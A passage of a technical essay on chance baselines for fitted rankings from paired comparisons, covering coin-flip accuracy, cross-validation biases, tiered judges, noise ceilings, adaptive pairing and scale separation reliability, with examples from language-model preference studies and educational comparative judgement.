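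The weight on the pair's own response is its leverage, which averages h over all pairs. Because the fit is a projection, the squares of all the weights in d add up to the leverage. The pair's own weight contributes h², so the weighted sum has variance h − h² = h(1 − h). Under coin flips this sum is independent of y, and it reverses the fitted favorite only if it points against y and is larger than h. Treating it as normally distributed gives

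accuracy ≈ Φ( h / √(h(1 − h)) ) = Φ( √(h/(1 − h)) )

For the 500-item design, h is 0.0557 and the accuracy is Φ(0.243), or 59.6%.

With many responses per pair, the observed share is itself approximately normal, and the judge's favorite depends on which side of one half it falls. The correlation between observed and fitted values is √h. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so

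accuracy ≈ 1/2 + arcsin(√h)/π

This is 57.6% for the 500-item design, which is lower than the figure for single responses because many majorities are narrow. A pair that splits 11–9 has little influence on the scores but counts as much toward accuracy as a pair that splits 16–4.

The baseline also depends on the counting method. Expected accuracy is about 59.1% after dropping the pairs that 20 coin flips leave tied. Counting single responses instead of majorities lowers it to approximately 1/2 + √(h/(2πk)) for k responses per pair, which is 52.1% for k = 20. Fixed random preferences give 59.6% whether we count majorities or single responses, because all 20 responses to a pair agree.

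Some of these figures can be checked exactly. When the judge has compared every pair once, maximum likelihood ranks the items by their number of wins. The exact accuracy is then the probability that the winner of a comparison has more wins than the loser, plus half the probability that they have equal wins.

| Items | Pairs | h | One response, formula | One response, exact | Majority of many responses, formula |
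|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 67% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 80.4% |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 79.3% | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 20 | 30 | 63% | 90.6% | – | 79.3% |
| 20 | 190 | 10% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| 144 | 10,296 | 1.4% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% |
| 500 | 8,965 | 5.6% | 59.6% | – | 57.6% |

The formulas assume independent coin flips and pairs chosen without regard to earlier responses. They also assume that all pairs have similar leverages and that scores are close enough together for maximum likelihood to behave like least squares. Uneven leverages lower the average slightly when h is small. When h is large, the weighted sum contains too few responses to be approximately normally distributed, and the single-response formula is almost five percentage points too high for the triangle. The figure of 90.6% for 20 items and 30 pairs is therefore approximate, but an in-sample accuracy of 85% on that design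 would still be no evidence of a ranking.

### The best possible ranking of random choices

Some other ranking may match more choices than the one fitted by maximum likelihood, because maximum likelihood does not maximize the number of matches. If each choice is drawn as an arrow between two items, the most choices any ranking can match is the number of arrows in the largest acyclic subgraph, which is the largest set of arrows with no directed cycle. The remaining arrows, called a minimum feedback arc set, are the choices that the best ranking gets wrong. In *On Sets of Consistent Arcs in a Tournament*, Erdős and Moon mention experiments with paired comparisons as one reason to study this problem. The same limit applies to the Thurstonian model with item-specific variances, because in that model the item with the higher mean always has a better than even chance of being chosen.

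Some ranking always matches at least half of the choices, since any choice that a ranking gets wrong is right in the reverse ranking. In 1990, Bonnie Berger and Peter Shor proved that the share matched by the best ranking exceeds one half by at least a constant times 1/√d, where d is the largest number of partners any item has. An item with d partners and random results typically has a surplus of about √d wins or losses. Placing the item above its partners if it has more wins, or below them if it has more losses, gains about √d matches out of d.

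Alon's *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations* extended the bound to weighted choices, so it still holds if a 20–0 result counts for more than an 11–9. *Feedback Arc Sets and Feedback Arc Set Decompositions* (Gutin, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) gives Alon's bound as a share of 1/2 + 1/(16√(2d)), which is only 50.7% for d = 36 partners. The bound is a guarantee for even the most cyclical data possible, and a ranking fitted to coin flips matches a much larger share of them.

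The guarantee is much stronger when items have few partners. Gutin, Lei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upper bounds on minimum size of feedback arc set of directed multigraphs* that if no item has more than five partners, some ranking matches at least two-thirds of the choices, however inconsistent the judge is.

More is known about complete graphs, where every pair of items is compared and a set of choices is called a tournament. According to *Paths with many shortcuts in tournaments* (2020), Joel Spencer proved that the best ranking of any tournament on n items matches more than half of the choices, by at least a constant times n^(3/2), and that for some tournaments the excess is no larger than this order. Wenceslas Fernandez de la Vega later simplified the proof of the upper bound and improved its constant. For coin flips, the excess is almost certainly below 1.73n^(3/2) when n is large.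 A tournament has about n²/2 pairs, so the excess as a share of them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is roughly the number of partners each item has. *All feedback arc sets of a random Turán tournament* (2021) reports that the exact constant for coin flips is unknown.

The accuracy of the fitted scores shrinks toward one half at the same rate. If every item has d partners, h is about 2/d, and the single-response formula gives an excess over one half of roughly 0.56/√d, which is 9.4 percentage points for 36 partners.

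For sparse graphs, *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for the Feedback Arc Set Problem in Random Graphs* (Diamond, Kon and Raphael, 2024) bounds the share of coin flips that the best ranking can match. Any one ranking matches each flip with probability one half, so its number of matches follows a binomial distribution and has only a small probability of being very high. Multiplying that probability by n!, the number of rankings, limits the chance that any ranking does so well. The resulting upper bound on the share is 1/2 + √(ln n / d), where d is now the average number of partners per item. For the 500-item design the bound is 92%, and the best ranking of coin flips has a negligible chance of exceeding it.

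The ceiling is loose. Diamond and colleagues compared it with the results of eight search algorithms that Kathrin Hanauer had run on random graphs, and found that halving its excess over 50% closely matched the average results. For the 500-item design, this gives about 71%, well above the 59.6% from maximum likelihood. The 71% is an extrapolation, since the graphs they plotted had at most 300 items. The factor √(ln n) also cannot persist on large complete graphs, where the excess is known to shrink as 1/√n. Still, an analyst who searches for the ranking with the highest accuracy needs a considerably higher chance baseline than one who fits scores by maximum likelihood.

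When the choices follow a real ranking, searching for the best-fitting ranking largely loses its advantage over counting wins. Kunisky, Spielman and Yu (2024), in *Inference of rankings planted in random tournaments*, studied complete graphs on n items in which each response follows a hidden ranking with probability 1/2 + γ. If γ is well above 1/√n, the share of responses matched by ranking items by number of wins exceeds one half by nearly as much as the share matched by the best-fitting ranking. For 144 items, 1/√n is about 8 percentage points.

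Much weaker rankings can be detected, even though no method can recover them. Kunisky and colleagues show that the spread in the items' win counts can be used to distinguish a hidden ranking from coin flips once γ is of order n^(−3/4), about 2 points for 144 items, and that no test can do so when γ is of smaller order. When every pair is compared exactly once, this spread is proportional to the variance explained by least squares, so variance explained is as sensitive to a weak ranking of this kind as any statistic can be, up to a constant factor.

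## Held-out accuracy under coin flips and under crude structure

Models fitted to single coin flips reach almost 60% in-sample accuracy on the 500-item design only because each flip influences the fitted scores. A held-out flip is independent of the training responses, and therefore of the scores fitted to them, so it matches the model's prediction with probability one half.

This argument does not depend on the number of parameters. Coin flips give an average held-out accuracy of 50% with 499 free means, with the 998 free parameters of the item-specific model, or with any penalty on the scores. But the argument does require the analyst to choose the held-out pairs without regard to their responses, and not to use those responses to choose settings such as the penalty. *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009) found that the lowest error among several settings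 is too optimistic, and that the bias tends to be larger when the data contain no signal. The best of ten unrelated predictors would average about 52.4% accuracy on 1,000 coin-flip pairs.

For a single held-out set, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, so the standard deviation of the accuracy is 0.5/√T for T test pairs.

| Test pairs | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of results | Standard deviation if ties are dropped |
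|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 points | 45.6% to 54.4% | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 46.9% to 53.1% | 1.7 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 48.6% to 51.4% | 0.8 points |

The 50.3% that Mazeika and colleagues report for coin flips is within one standard deviation of 50% for all three sizes.

The last column matters because 20 fair flips split 10–10 on 17.6% of pairs, which leaves no majority to predict. Dropping these pairs, or counting each as half a match, keeps the average accuracy at 50%. Counting them as errors lowers it to 41.2%, and counting them as matches raises it to 58.8%. Awarding every tie to the item listed first is harmless only if the listing order is unrelated to the fitted scores.

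### Cross-validation

In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the pairs into five groups and predicts each group from a fit to the other four. The average accuracy under coin flips is still 50%, but accuracy varies more than the binomial formula implies because pairs in different groups affect each other's predictions. If the flip on one pair shifts the fitted scores toward a correct prediction for a second pair, the flip on the second does the same for the first, so the two predictions tend to be right or wrong together.

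Under the least-squares approximation used for in-sample accuracy, this dependence multiplies the variance by about 1 + 2/π, or 1.64. If each of the 8,965 pairs is tested once, the standard deviation is therefore about 0.7 points instead of 0.5. In *The Same Analysis Approach*, Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) cite earlier brain-imaging findings that cross-validated accuracies are not binomially distributed. They recommend running the complete analysis on simulated null data, which gives the correct spread without any approximation.

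Cross-validation can also give accuracy far below 50% when the data have fixed totals. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the analyst holds out the first pair, the other two put B above C and C above A, so the model wrongly predicts that B beats A. The same happens with each of the other pairs, so accuracy is 0%. This occurs in any complete set of comparisons in which every item wins exactly half the time, because removing a pair leaves its winner with a worse record than its loser.

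Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, explain the general mechanism. Removing one example shifts the average label of the remaining examples away from that example's label, and most models lean toward the average. When they trained logistic regressions on random data, leaving out one example at a time, positive examples scored higher than negative ones an average of 23% of the time instead of 50%. Independent coin flips avoid this bias on average because the number of wins per item can vary, but the bias remains in a simulation that forces every item to win half its comparisons.

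A balanced presentation order can also hold the totals constant. Görgen and colleagues give an example with two conditions, each shown first in half of the runs, in which the measurements depend only on which condition came first. Leaving out one run at a time gives 0% accuracy.

The same thing happens with a judge who always picks the first option. Averaging the two orders leaves every pair tied at 10–10, and holding out one response makes it 9–10, so the model always predicts the opposite of the held-out response. As a remedy, Austin and colleagues tested keeping the totals equal in every training set, which here means holding out equal numbers of responses from the two orders.

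### Holding out responses, pairs or items

With 20 responses per pair, the analyst can hold out four responses from every pair or all 20 responses from a fifth of the pairs. If the responses are fair coin flips, held-out accuracy is 50% with either split, but the two splits give different accuracies when the judge is consistent.

Under fixed random preferences, the four held-out responses on a pair are identical to the 16 used for fitting, so held-out accuracy equals in-sample accuracy. This is about 60% on the 500-item design and would be about 90% on the small design of 20 items and 30 pairs. Holding out whole pairs brings the average back to 50% on both designs, because the random direction of one pair is independent of the direction of any other.

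De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017), in *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*, split their data by pair, dividing the pairs that interacted into five groups. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, also divide pairs of items into five folds, and hold out every comparison of a pair together, including its rewordings and both presentation orders. If some rewordings stayed in the training data, the split would be partly by response.

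The 50% baseline also depends on the definition of accuracy. For repeated comparisons, De Bacco and colleagues define it as one minus the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed share. If 20 coin flips decide the responses for each pair, the observed share differs from one half by 8.8 percentage points on average, so predicting one half for every pair scores 91%. With one response per pair, the same prediction scores 50%.

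A stricter split holds out items. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* describes a scheme by Park and Marcotte that sorts test pairs by whether both, one or neither of their members appeared in the training data. *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction* found lower but more realistic scores when the test pairs contained new drugs. A model can do well on familiar drugs by learning which ones interact with many others, but that doesn't help it predict the interactions of a new drug.

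Such a test cannot evaluate a model with one free score per item, because no training response involves the new item and every value of its score fits the data equally well. A penalty would give all new items the average score, so the model would give two new items equal chances of winning. If only one item is new, the model can predict that the familiar item will win only if its score is above average. This prediction is right 75% of the time for a judge with a perfect ranking, but it tests only the familiar item's score.

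Testing on new items requires a model that calculates scores from the items' properties. Mazeika and colleagues built one by training linear functions to predict each outcome's fitted mean and variance from a language model's internal activations. For a free-score model, the split by pair is the appropriate test because it measures whether scores learned from some pairs predict the results for other pairs.

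### Judges with crude structure

Held-out accuracy well above 50% rules out coin flips and fixed random preferences, but several kinds of judge without a detailed ranking can also reach it. It helps to also report decisiveness, the average share of responses that go to the more popular option in each pair. Mazeika and colleagues call it average confidence and use it as a rough measure of completeness.

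With 20 coin flips per pair, expected decisiveness is 58.8%, because most pairs split unevenly by chance. Mazeika and colleagues report 58.7% for their random baseline. A value near 59% is therefore not evidence of a preference.

The table assumes 20 responses per pair, randomly chosen test pairs, and enough training pairs to recover whatever order exists. Ties count as half a match.

| Judge | Decisiveness | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
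|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 58.8% | 50% |
| Fixed random preferences | 100% | 50% |
| Always the first option; each pair shown in one random order | 100% | 50% |
| Always the first option; each pair shown in the order of a fixed list | 100% | Close to 100% |
| Always the first option; both orders averaged | 50% | 50%, all ties |
| Prefers items with a feature that 20% of them have | 72% | 66% |
| Prefers the longer description | 100% | Close to 100% |
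| Two equal tiers | 79% | 75% |
| Four equal tiers | 90% | 87.5% |
| Six equal tiers | 93% | 91.7% |

A judge who always picks the first option shows why the order of presentation matters. If the program draws the order of each pair at random and uses it for all 20 responses, the choices are fixed random preferences. If it always shows the lower-numbered item first, the judge always picks that item, and the model recovers the item numbering as a ranking.

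Averaging the two orders removes this false ranking and leaves only ties. An analyst who fits one order and tests on the other gets an accuracy of one minus the in-sample accuracy, or about 40% on the 500-item design if the first order was random. Chawla and colleagues present every pair in both orders and label the items randomly, so that a preference for a particular label cannot consistently favor one item.

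Averaging does not remove a preference for a surface feature. If a judge always picks the longer description and no two descriptions have the same length, the choices are perfectly coherent, and no accuracy statistic can distinguish them from preferences about the outcomes themselves. Detecting such a rule requires a different experiment, such as rewriting the same outcomes at different lengths.

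### The accuracy of a tiered judge

Suppose the items fall into q ordered tiers. The judge always prefers an item from a higher tier and flips a coin between items in the same tier. A model that has learned the tiers is right on every pair from different tiers and on half of the pairs from the same tier. If tier i contains a fraction pi of the items, two randomly chosen items share a tier with probability Σpi², so

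accuracy = 1 − ½ Σ pi²

For equal tiers, each pi is 1/q and the sum is 1/q, which gives

accuracy = 1 − 1/(2q)

Two tiers give 75% accuracy, four give 87.5%, six give 91.7%, and only ten are needed for 95%. Uneven tiers give lower accuracy than the same number of equal tiers. If 10% of the items are good, 10% are bad and the rest are neutral, the accuracy is 67%, compared with 83% for three equal tiers.

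Accuracy in the nineties therefore rules out random answers but is also compatible with a coarse sorting from good to bad. A judge with six tiers comes close to the 92.0% accuracy and 90.3% average confidence that Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o. A finer ranking with less consistent answers could give the same two numbers, so they don't show that GPT-4o has six tiers. A judge with six tiers would have no preference between the two outcomes in about 83 of every 500 test pairs.

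Dropping ties can make the tiers look even more like a full ranking. With six tiers and 20 coin flips on each pair within a tier, it raises the accuracy from 91.7% to 92.9%. The effect is much larger if the judge picks the first option whenever two items share a tier. Averaging over both orders then makes every such pair an exact tie, so dropping ties leaves only pairs from different tiers, and the reported accuracy is 100% even with two tiers. A study that drops ties needs to report how many it dropped.

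### Separating tiers from a fine ranking

To look for a ranking finer than six tiers, the analyst can rank the items using the training pairs, cut the ranking into six equal groups, and score only the held-out pairs whose items fall in the same group. The expected accuracy on these pairs is 50% if the items have only six true tiers, and higher if the true ranking is finer. Of 1,000 random test pairs, about 167 fall within a group, so the standard deviation under coin flips is 3.9 points. An accuracy of 60% would therefore stand out from chance, but 55% would not. Choosing extra test pairs within the groups is an easy way to reduce this standard deviation.

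Plotting held-out accuracy against the distance between fitted scores avoids choosing the number of groups. For a tiered judge, accuracy stays near 50% for pairs within a tier and jumps to 100% for pairs from different tiers. For a judge who follows a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spread scores, accuracy rises gradually with distance. The fitted scores alone are not enough to show this difference, because chance wins spread out the scores within a tier and can make them look like a continuous ranking.

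The repeated responses can distinguish between two possible causes of low accuracy on close pairs. If the judge's answers to a pair split evenly, the judge may be indifferent or may be picking by position. If the judge answers each close pair consistently but the model predicts only half of them, the judge has stable preferences that no ranking captures.

*Learning when to rank* (Morel-Balbi and Kirkley, 2025) compares the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a version that gives items the same score unless the data justify separating them. The comparison uses posterior odds, which measure how much more probable one fitted ranking is than the other, given the data and the prior assumptions.

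They simulated 50 items in three tiers. On very sparse data, their method put all the items in one tier, while the Bradley-Terry model still produced a complete ranking. With more data, their method recovered the three tiers. But when the tiers were close in strength and the data were dense, the posterior odds favored the Bradley-Terry model, which gave the items 50 separate ranks although there were only three tiers.

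The opposite error occurred in simulations of 150 items with 150 different scores. When data were sparse, the odds favored the model with shared scores because there was too little evidence to separate the items. A result favoring tiers can therefore reflect a shortage of data, while overfitting can produce a full ranking. Accuracy on held-out close pairs helps check for both problems.

Tiered data also cause problems for ranking methods in general. De Bacco and colleagues simulated 102 items in three tiers and compared several methods' rankings with the true order. Many methods became less accurate as the noise fell. Their own method, SpringRank, did well partly because items in the same tier were more likely to meet, so the fact that two items had been compared was evidence that they were close in rank. That evidence is missing when a researcher chooses the pairs at random.

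### The limit set by noisy responses

If the judge prefers one option in each pair with probability 0.7, even a model with the judge's exact probabilities can predict at most 70% of single responses on average. Majorities are easier to predict because averaging removes some of the noise. The table gives the limits for judges who are equally decisive on every pair, again counting ties as half a match.

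| Judge's true split on every pair | Accuracy, single responses | Accuracy, majority of 20 | Variance explained, 1 response per pair | Variance explained, 20 responses per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 60% | 81% | 4% | 45% |
| 70–30 | 70% | 97% | 16% | 79% |
| 90–10 | 90% | Almost 100% | 64% | 97% |

Each limit on variance explained is the total signal in the observed shares divided by the total signal plus noise. For a pair with true probability p and k responses, the signal is (p − ½)² and the noise variance is p(1 − p)/k. For a 70–30 judge with 20 responses, the limit is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0105), or 79%.

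In *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, Jerdee and Newman (2023) model luck as one of two reasons why single outcomes can be unpredictable. A fraction α of contests are pure coin flips, which caps accuracy at 1 − α/2 however far apart the scores are. Chawla and colleagues add the same term to their model because language models' responses sometimes include a refusal to choose and a statement that the pick is random.

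The other reason is that the competitors may be close in strength. Jerdee and Newman measure this by the "depth of competition", the number of skill levels between a typical pair, where a player one level higher wins 73% of the time. They estimate a depth of about 1.0 for professional basketball and 4.25 for computer science departments hiring each other's graduates. If scores are normally distributed and there is no luck, someone who knew the scores exactly would correctly predict about 67% of single outcomes at a depth of 1.0 and 88% at 4.25. Depth is not a count of tiers, however, since two groups can be many levels apart with no order inside either of them.

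For a real judge the true probabilities are unknown, but the analyst can estimate the limit by splitting the responses. With 20 responses per pair, the steps are:

1. Divide the responses on each pair into two halves of ten.
2. Calculate the share for the first item in each half.
3. Calculate the correlation r between the two sets of shares, entering every pair in both directions so that the average share is one half.
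4. Convert r to the reliability of all 20 responses with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r).

The last step is necessary because each half has twice the noise variance of the full set. For the 70–30 judge, r is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.021) = 0.66, and the formula gives 0.79, the limit in the table. This reliability is the limit on variance explained, and its square root, here 0.89, is the limit on the correlation. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, note that neuroscientists commonly mistake the reliability itself for the highest possible correlation.

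Split halves also give a range for the accuracy limit. If a is the share of pairs on which the majorities of the two halves agree, the best possible accuracy in predicting one half's majority is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. For the 70–30 judge, the halves agree on 82% of pairs, so the limit is between 82% and 90%. It is at the top of this range because this judge is equally decisive on every pair. The limit for predicting the majority of all 20 responses is 97%.

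These limits measure consistency, whether or not a ranking exists. Under fixed random preferences, the two halves agree perfectly, so both limits are 100%, but accuracy on held-out pairs is 50%. Such a gap is evidence against a single ranking. If accuracy is 80% and the limit is 81%, there is little left for a better model to explain. The comparison requires held-out predictions because in-sample fit can exceed the limit. For coin flips on the 500-item design, the limit on variance explained is zero, but the fitted scores still explain 5.6% in sample.

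The two halves must also contain different responses. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked language models the same questions with and without irrelevant text, collecting 20 responses per condition. The correlation between a model's uncertainty about a question and the change in its accuracy was only 0.21 when they estimated each from separate responses. The relationship had seemed strong when both estimates used the same responses, but shared noise had produced much of it.

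Each half needs five responses in each presentation order. If the judge always picks the first option and the analyst splits the responses at random, an item's extra wins in one half are missing from the other, and the correlation is −1. A weaker position bias lowers the estimate by less. Maier and colleagues found that existing estimators can set the limit too low, such as when conditions vary between repetitions. Mixing differently worded questions could have this effect on choice data. A limit that is too low makes the model's fit look closer to perfect than it is.

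## How choosing pairs adaptively changes the baseline

The formula for the fitted share, h = (n − 1)/m, holds only when the choice of pairs does not depend on the responses. Many studies choose pairs adaptively, using earlier responses to pick the next ones, because this can give a more accurate ranking for the same number of questions. Mazeika and colleagues chose most of the 8,965 pairs in the main worked example this way. When the responses are coin flips, adaptive selection raises the in-sample fit well above h, and in educational assessment it has made random judgments look highly reliable.

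### The selection rule for the 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues begin with a random graph in which every outcome has two partners, which takes 500 pairs. They fit their Thurstonian model to the responses on these pairs, then add pairs in batches of 500:

1. For every pair not yet asked, the program calculates the difference between the two fitted means and the total number of partners the two outcomes have had.
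2. It keeps the pairs that are in both the lowest 10% of differences and the lowest 20% of partner totals. If too few pairs qualify, it relaxes both limits by a factor of 1.5.
3. It draws 500 of the qualifying pairs at random, adding other unasked pairs if it still has too few.
4. It asks about the new pairs and refits the model to all the responses so far.

The budget for N outcomes is 2N log₂N pairs, or 8,965 for 500 outcomes. The starting graph and 17 full batches would total 9,000 pairs, so the calculations below treat the design as 18 groups of 500 pairs.

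In the first fit, each item has only two partners, so the comparison graph consists of one or more separate rings. With 500 items, there are about three rings on average, and the chance of a single ring is about 8%. The responses don't show how items in different rings compare, so the relative positions of those items depend on the program's starting values or penalties. The fitted share of this graph is over 99%, so if the responses are coin flips, the first fitted means are almost pure noise. The program then uses those means to choose the next 500 pairs.

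In an optional last step, the program adds the model's confident predictions about pairs that nobody asked about to the data as "pseudolabels" and refits. Pseudolabels agree with the model that produced them, so any fit statistic that counts them is too high. Suppose that a judge has fixed random preferences, the 8,965 pairs are a random selection, and the confidence threshold is 0.7. About 7.5% of the remaining 115,785 pairs would pass the threshold. Counting these roughly 8,700 pseudolabels with the real pairs would raise in-sample accuracy from 60% to almost 80%, but accuracy on real held-out responses would still average 50%.

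### Three rounds of coin flips

A small example shows how adaptive pairing creates order in random data. Suppose eight items are equally good and a coin decides every comparison. In each round, the analyst pairs items with equal records, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and avoids rematches. The table lists the winner of each pair first.

| Round | Results | Records after the round |
|---|---|---|
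| 1 | A–B, C–D, E–F, G–H | A, C, E, G: 1–0; B, D, F, H: 0–1 |
| 2 | A–C, E–G, B–D, F–H | A, E: 2–0; B, C, F, G: 1–1; D, H: 0–2 |
| 3 | A–E, B–G, C–F, D–H | A: 3–0; B, C, E: 2–1; D, F, G: 1–2; H: 0–3 |

After the first round, A, C, E and G are ahead only by luck. In the second round they are compared with each other, so as a group they must win two comparisons and lose two, however good or bad they are. An even record against opponents with high scores keeps an item's own score high, so the second round does not correct the luck of the first. If the analyst had paired items at random, these four would often have been compared with first-round losers, lost about half of those comparisons, and given up much of their lead.

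A least-squares fit gives A a score of 1.5, B, C and E a score of 0.5, D, F and G a score of −0.5, and H a score of −1.5. In all 12 comparisons the winner's score is exactly 1 higher than the loser's, so the fit explains 100% of the variance. If the analyst had fixed the same 12 pairs in advance, a fit to coin flips would have explained 7/12 of the variance, or 58%, on average. The scores would have been closer together, with a typical standard deviation of 0.55 instead of 0.87.

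Adaptive pairing regularly produces this kind of order, though this run is tidier than most. Over all possible results, the variance explained averages roughly three-quarters, and the chance that some ranking matches all 12 flips is 47/48, or 98%. The pairs in the table connect the items like the edges of a cube. If those same pairs had been fixed in advance, the chance would be only 45%.

### The baseline for 500 outcomes

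The same mechanism operates in large designs, and least squares gives a rough idea of its size. Write each coin flip as +1 or −1. Let d be the fitted difference for a pair just before its flip, and let r be the variance that d would have under coin flips if the pairs were fixed in advance. Adding the flip and refitting changes the explained sum of squares by an average of

(r − d²)/(1 + r)

With pairs fixed in advance, d² averages r, so once the graph is connected, the explained sum of squares stays at n − 1 on average. An adaptive rule picks pairs with d close to zero, so each new comparison changes the explained sum of squares by about r/(1 + r) on average, which is always positive. Under the 10% limit, d is small. If the differences are normally distributed, the mean square of the smallest tenth is about 0.5% of the mean square of all of them.

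The quantity r/(1 + r) is the leverage of the new pair after it joins the graph. Leverages in a connected graph of 500 items add up to 499. When the graph has k groups of 500 pairs, the newest group therefore accounts for about 499/k if leverages are fairly even. Over all 18 groups, the explained sum of squares is about

499 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/18) ≈ 1,744

This is 19% of the total of 9,000, more than three times the fitted share. The other statistics follow from the formulas for pairs fixed in advance, with 19% in place of h.

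| Coin flips on the 500-item design | Pairs fixed in advance | Adaptive pairs, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 5.6% | 19% |
| In-sample accuracy, one flip per pair | 59.6% | 69% |
| In-sample accuracy, majority of many flips | 57.6% | 65% |
| Log-likelihood gain | 250 nats | 870 nats |

These estimates are probably too high, because the selected differences are not exactly zero and the program sometimes relaxes its limits. They also assume equal variances for all items. But they show that a chi-squared test is useless here even for independent coin flips, since the expected gain exceeds its chi-squared value by almost 40 standard deviations. Fixed random preferences give about the same variance explained but a log-likelihood gain 20 times as large.

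### Close pairs and a real ranking

When the judge has a real ranking, the same rule can lower in-sample accuracy. As the fitted scores improve, the program selects more pairs whose true scores are close, which are the hardest to predict.

Suppose a judge follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Someone who knew the true scores would correctly predict 83% of single responses on random pairs, but only 54% on the 10% of pairs with the closest scores. Accuracy would fall less for a judge who answers close comparisons consistently.

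Adaptive selection raises in-sample accuracy when the answers are coin flips and lowers it when they come from a hesitant judge with a real ranking. An in-sample accuracy of 70% on adaptively chosen pairs could come from either, although the two would be easy to tell apart on randomly chosen pairs.

### Scale separation reliability

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from educational assessment, where examiners compare pairs of essays or portfolios instead of marking each one. They call the method comparative judgement, or adaptive comparative judgement when earlier decisions determine the next pairs. Its usual measure of quality is scale separation reliability (SSR), which, as Verhavert, in *Scale Separation Reliability*, explains, comes from Rasch modeling, a family of methods for analyzing tests. SSR estimates the proportion of variance in the fitted scores that reflects real differences:

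SSR = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the fitted scores)

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early use of the adaptive method. In 2009, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 school design portfolios, less than 6% of the possible pairs. The first four rounds followed the Swiss system. After that, the software paired portfolios whose scores were about 0.67 logits (units of log-odds) apart, so the better one had odds of about 2 to 1 of winning. The fitted scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67. Their ratio was 4.45, which gives an SSR of 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95.

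If the pairs are fixed in advance and the judgments are coin flips, the scores vary about as much as their standard errors predict, so SSR is close to zero. Adaptive pairing raises SSR by spreading out the scores, as in the three-round example, and by reducing the calculated standard errors, because a comparison between items with similar scores counts as more informative. The standard error formula treats the pairs as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from choosing pairs based on chance results.

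### Random judgments with a reliability above 0.8

In 2015 Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organization Cambridge Assessment, tested adaptive pairing by simulation. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, report that adaptive pairing could produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data, which contain no real differences to measure. An SSR of 0.8 means the variance of the scores is five times the average squared error, and an examiner would normally take it as a sign of a good scale.

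Alastair Pollitt, who introduced the adaptive method, replied that the simulations did not resemble real assessments. Pollitt's own simulations took their spread of true scores from earlier adaptive studies. Bramley and a colleague, Sylvia Vitello, considered this circular, because adaptive pairing might have exaggerated the spread in those studies.

Bramley and Vitello then ran a trial with real scripts. The material was 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, the task was a diary entry or blog post, and a typical essay was about 500 words long. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, describe the three parts of the trial:

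- In the adaptive part, 18 judges made an average of 14.4 comparisons per essay. The software began with random pairs and gradually moved to the pairs it rated most informative.
- In the round-robin part, judges from the same group compared 20 of the essays with nearly all the others in that set, which gave a scale free of adaptive selection.
- In the random part, 16 different judges compared randomly chosen pairs, with an average of 13.3 comparisons per essay.

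The adaptive part had an SSR of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after Bramley and Vitello used the round-robin results to correct for the stretched scale. The random part had an SSR of 0.72. If the average error stayed the same, the fall means that the corrected adaptive scores had less than a fifth of the variance of the uncorrected ones.

The gap between 0.84 and 0.72 could reflect a real gain from adaptive pairing, but the two parts also had different judges. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) compared both scales with two outside measures, the principal examiner's marks for the same essay and for a different essay by the same candidate. The scale from random pairs correlated slightly more strongly with these marks, despite its much lower SSR.

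A study for the International Baccalaureate, in which two teams of judges ranked the same essays, found a similar problem. Kimbell reports an SSR of 0.95 but a correlation of only 0.64 between the two teams' results. If both teams had judged the same quality with a reliability of 0.95, the correlation should have been about 0.95. Differences between the teams' standards could explain part of the shortfall. In two studies of mathematics assessment with the same software, SSR was about 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, so SSR is not always inflated this much.

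### Changes to the software

Digital Assess, the company that ran the adaptive software, investigated and changed its method. Kimbell, who worked on the project that developed adaptive comparative judgement, describes simulations by two of the company's researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch. They simulated 100 items over 40 rounds, varied the spread of true quality and the gap between paired items, and repeated each setting 40 times. SSR was too high in the first ten rounds under every setting. It was most inflated when pairing was strongly adaptive and judges were inconsistent. With highly discriminating judges, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability about ten rounds earlier than random pairing.

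Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended a gap of at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits between paired items. They also set the minimum number of rounds for relying on SSR at 15 for a gap of 1.5 and 12 for a gap of 2.5. In conversations with Kimbell in 2020, Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 and 15 rounds would remove the inflation if the true scores had a standard deviation of about 1.9.

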